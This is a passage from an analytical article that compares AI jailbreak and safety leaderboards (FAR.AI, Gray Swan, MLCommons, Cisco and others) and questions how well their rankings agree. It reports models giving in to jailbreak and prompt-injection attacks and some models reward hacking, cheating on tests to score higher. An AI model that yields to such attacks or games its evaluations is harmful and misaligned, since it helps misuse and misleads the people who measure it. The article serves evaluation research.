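Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a model that has refused a request 14 times may keep refusing it. Still, putting the 2.3% and the 2.9% in one list would make two very different results look similar.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack models without knowing which model they face. In one from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants can adapt to a model's answers, so the competitions usefully complement FAR.AI's fixed attacks. But only 1,179 participants broke at least one model, so the rates may depend on which models a skilled minority spent the most time attacking.

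According to iAfrica, Gray Swan pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model it also ranks. The partnership doesn't seem to have gotten Nvidia a good result, since Nemotron came last on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

### MLCommons' benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model performs when someone tries to jailbreak it. It tested 39 models with its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, and all of them did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test. An MLCommons white paper defines this difference, the "Resilience Gap", as the share of acceptable answers under normal conditions minus the share under attack, with the same evaluators and grades in both tests.

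The gap helps a developer see how much of a model's good behaviour depends on users being polite, but it's a poor way to rank models. Take two invented examples:

| | Acceptable answers normally | Under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| Model B | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Model B has the smaller gap but gives more than twice as many unacceptable answers under attack. A ranking should use the scores under attack, with the gap as extra information.

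MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* removes the models' names, so outsiders can't use the published results to choose between products. It reports that no system earned the top safety grade, Excellent, and that three earned Very Good. MLCommons still calls the benchmark a draft. A follow-up it released in February 2026 offers a method for classifying and selecting attacks, and states that it isn't a benchmark. MLCommons explains that organisations have been testing different collections of attacks, often without defining them clearly, so others can't reproduce the results or judge what they cover.

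### Whether the orders agree

Two rankings can be compared only where they include the same models, and few published results do. In FAR.AI's test, random and expert-built attacks put the four models in the same order and revealed mostly the same weak domains. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the rank correlation between the two methods' success rates was 0.93, where 1 means identical order. But both sets of attacks drew on the same techniques and were scored by the same judge, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be.

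A separate leaderboard from the security company F5 gives FAR.AI's order limited support. In F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* (2026), Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The comparison covers only these two models, and F5 sells security products, though it isn't obvious why that would lead it to favour either developer.

Gray Swan's December results can't directly confirm FAR.AI's ranking, because the most prominent of them cover later model versions. The nearest comparison is between developers. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did better than Gemini 4 Neon on chemical and biological misuse, just as GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's tests.

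#### Across hazards

The three models in the Gray Swan table above rank in the same order on all three hazards. This is some evidence of a general difference in quality, but two of the models come from one developer and probably share much of their training.

The top-ranked models differ between reward hacking and prompt injection. iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for reward hacking, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon came first for prompt injection. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did very badly on reward hacking, cheating 62.8% of the time. Because Flash is a different model from Argon and Carbon, these results don't show that Google's models resist prompt injection but cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* takes such figures as a sign that a model's performance varies with the type of test. That may well be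 true, but none of the models the article names has a figure for both tests.

#### Across ways of testing the same hazard

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* has better evidence that a ranking can change with the type of attack. Cisco tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over a conversation. For eight of the models, the success rates of the two types differed by more than 15 percentage points. The rate was higher in conversations for some models and lower for others.

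Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% in the single-message test to 73.35% in longer conversations, while Amazon's Nova Lite fell by 34.74 points. Nova Lite must therefore have started at 34.74% or higher, which is worse than Gemini, and ended at 65.26% or lower, which is better. The two models swapped places even though one company tested both and the goal was the same.

GPT-5.4 also got worse in conversations, going from 2.74% to 24.68%, but stayed ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in both tests. Large differences seem to survive a change of method more often than small ones, though three models are too few to establish this. The table shows where the same models appear in more than one test:

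| Tests | Models in both | Order |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's random and expert-built attacks | All four | Same |
| FAR.AI and F5 | Fable 5, Grok 4.5 | Same |
| Gray Swan on chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon | Same |
| Cisco's single messages and conversations | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro | Same |
| Cisco's single messages and conversations | Nova Lite, Gemini 3 Pro | Reversed |

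The table can't include MLCommons' results without the names. A full comparison would need at least a dozen models that several laboratories tested in the same month.

### The product that customers use

Timm and colleagues sent their requests directly to each developer's API and read the text it returned. They didn't give the models tools or let them act as agents. The results therefore don't cover any instructions, filters or data that a customer's product adds.

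Much of the protection FAR.AI measured also comes from safeguards outside the model. When the researchers sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's API blocked every request before the model could answer, while Gemini's API blocked none of the cyber requests. Fable 5's result therefore doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards.

Sometimes even the model is different. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* describes tests by NBC News in which GPT-5 refused all 20 attempts. ChatGPT could switch users to the smaller GPT-5-mini once they reached a usage limit, and GPT-5-mini gave in 49% of the time. An accurate ranking of GPT-5 would have misled anyone who read it as a ranking of ChatGPT. (Twenty refusals are also weak evidence, since by the same calculation as before the true success rate could be as high as 14%.)

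The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often safeguards block harmless requests, so a product that refused every request would tie for first with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that change after the test

Test results can go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak that led to the export controls. Fable 5 had different safeguards in early June, so a tester who ran the same attacks then might have ranked it differently.

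A new version can also improve in one domain and get worse in others. Expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks, or more, on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as developers release new models, and Gray Swan publishes a separate report for each release. That keeps the rankings current, but developers can change filters between releases without changing the model's name, so each score should include the test date.

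### Success rates and harm

An attack success rate counts harmful answers without measuring how much harm each could do. FAR.AI weights all requests in a domain equally. Some of its outside experts thought certain chemistry and explosives requests could have legitimate uses, but answering one of those counts as much as answering a request that is plainly about killing people.

The published rates don't measure how much harm a successful answer would do, and this missing information can reverse a ranking. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded about four times as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra. If a successful answer from Astra were more than about four times as useful to an attacker, Astra would do more expected harm per attempt despite its better score. For biological weapons, Astra's answer would have to be only a little more than twice as useful.

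Davies found that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so testers can't assume that models which are easy to jailbreak are also less capable. Ranking models by expected harm would therefore also require testing them without their safeguards, and even those tests would leave out how many people try to misuse each product.

### Grading companies on what they disclose

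The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies instead of models, and relies largely on what the companies have disclosed. It looks at safety frameworks, evaluations and transparency. For example, it credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and with publishing the instructions its models receive. An earlier evidence sheet from the institute records which outside groups tested models before release, what they tested and how long they had access.

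Prompting a model would not reveal these facts. A tester who sends Grok a thousand attacks learns nothing about who at xAI can stop a release. But a company can improve its disclosures without improving its product. The index lists xAI among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks, and in the same month FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. The Future of Life Institute itself criticizes the new frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

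*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public disclosure isn't enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many security details confidential and outsiders would need expertise to interpret them. It proposes that independent auditors examine non-public information. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.
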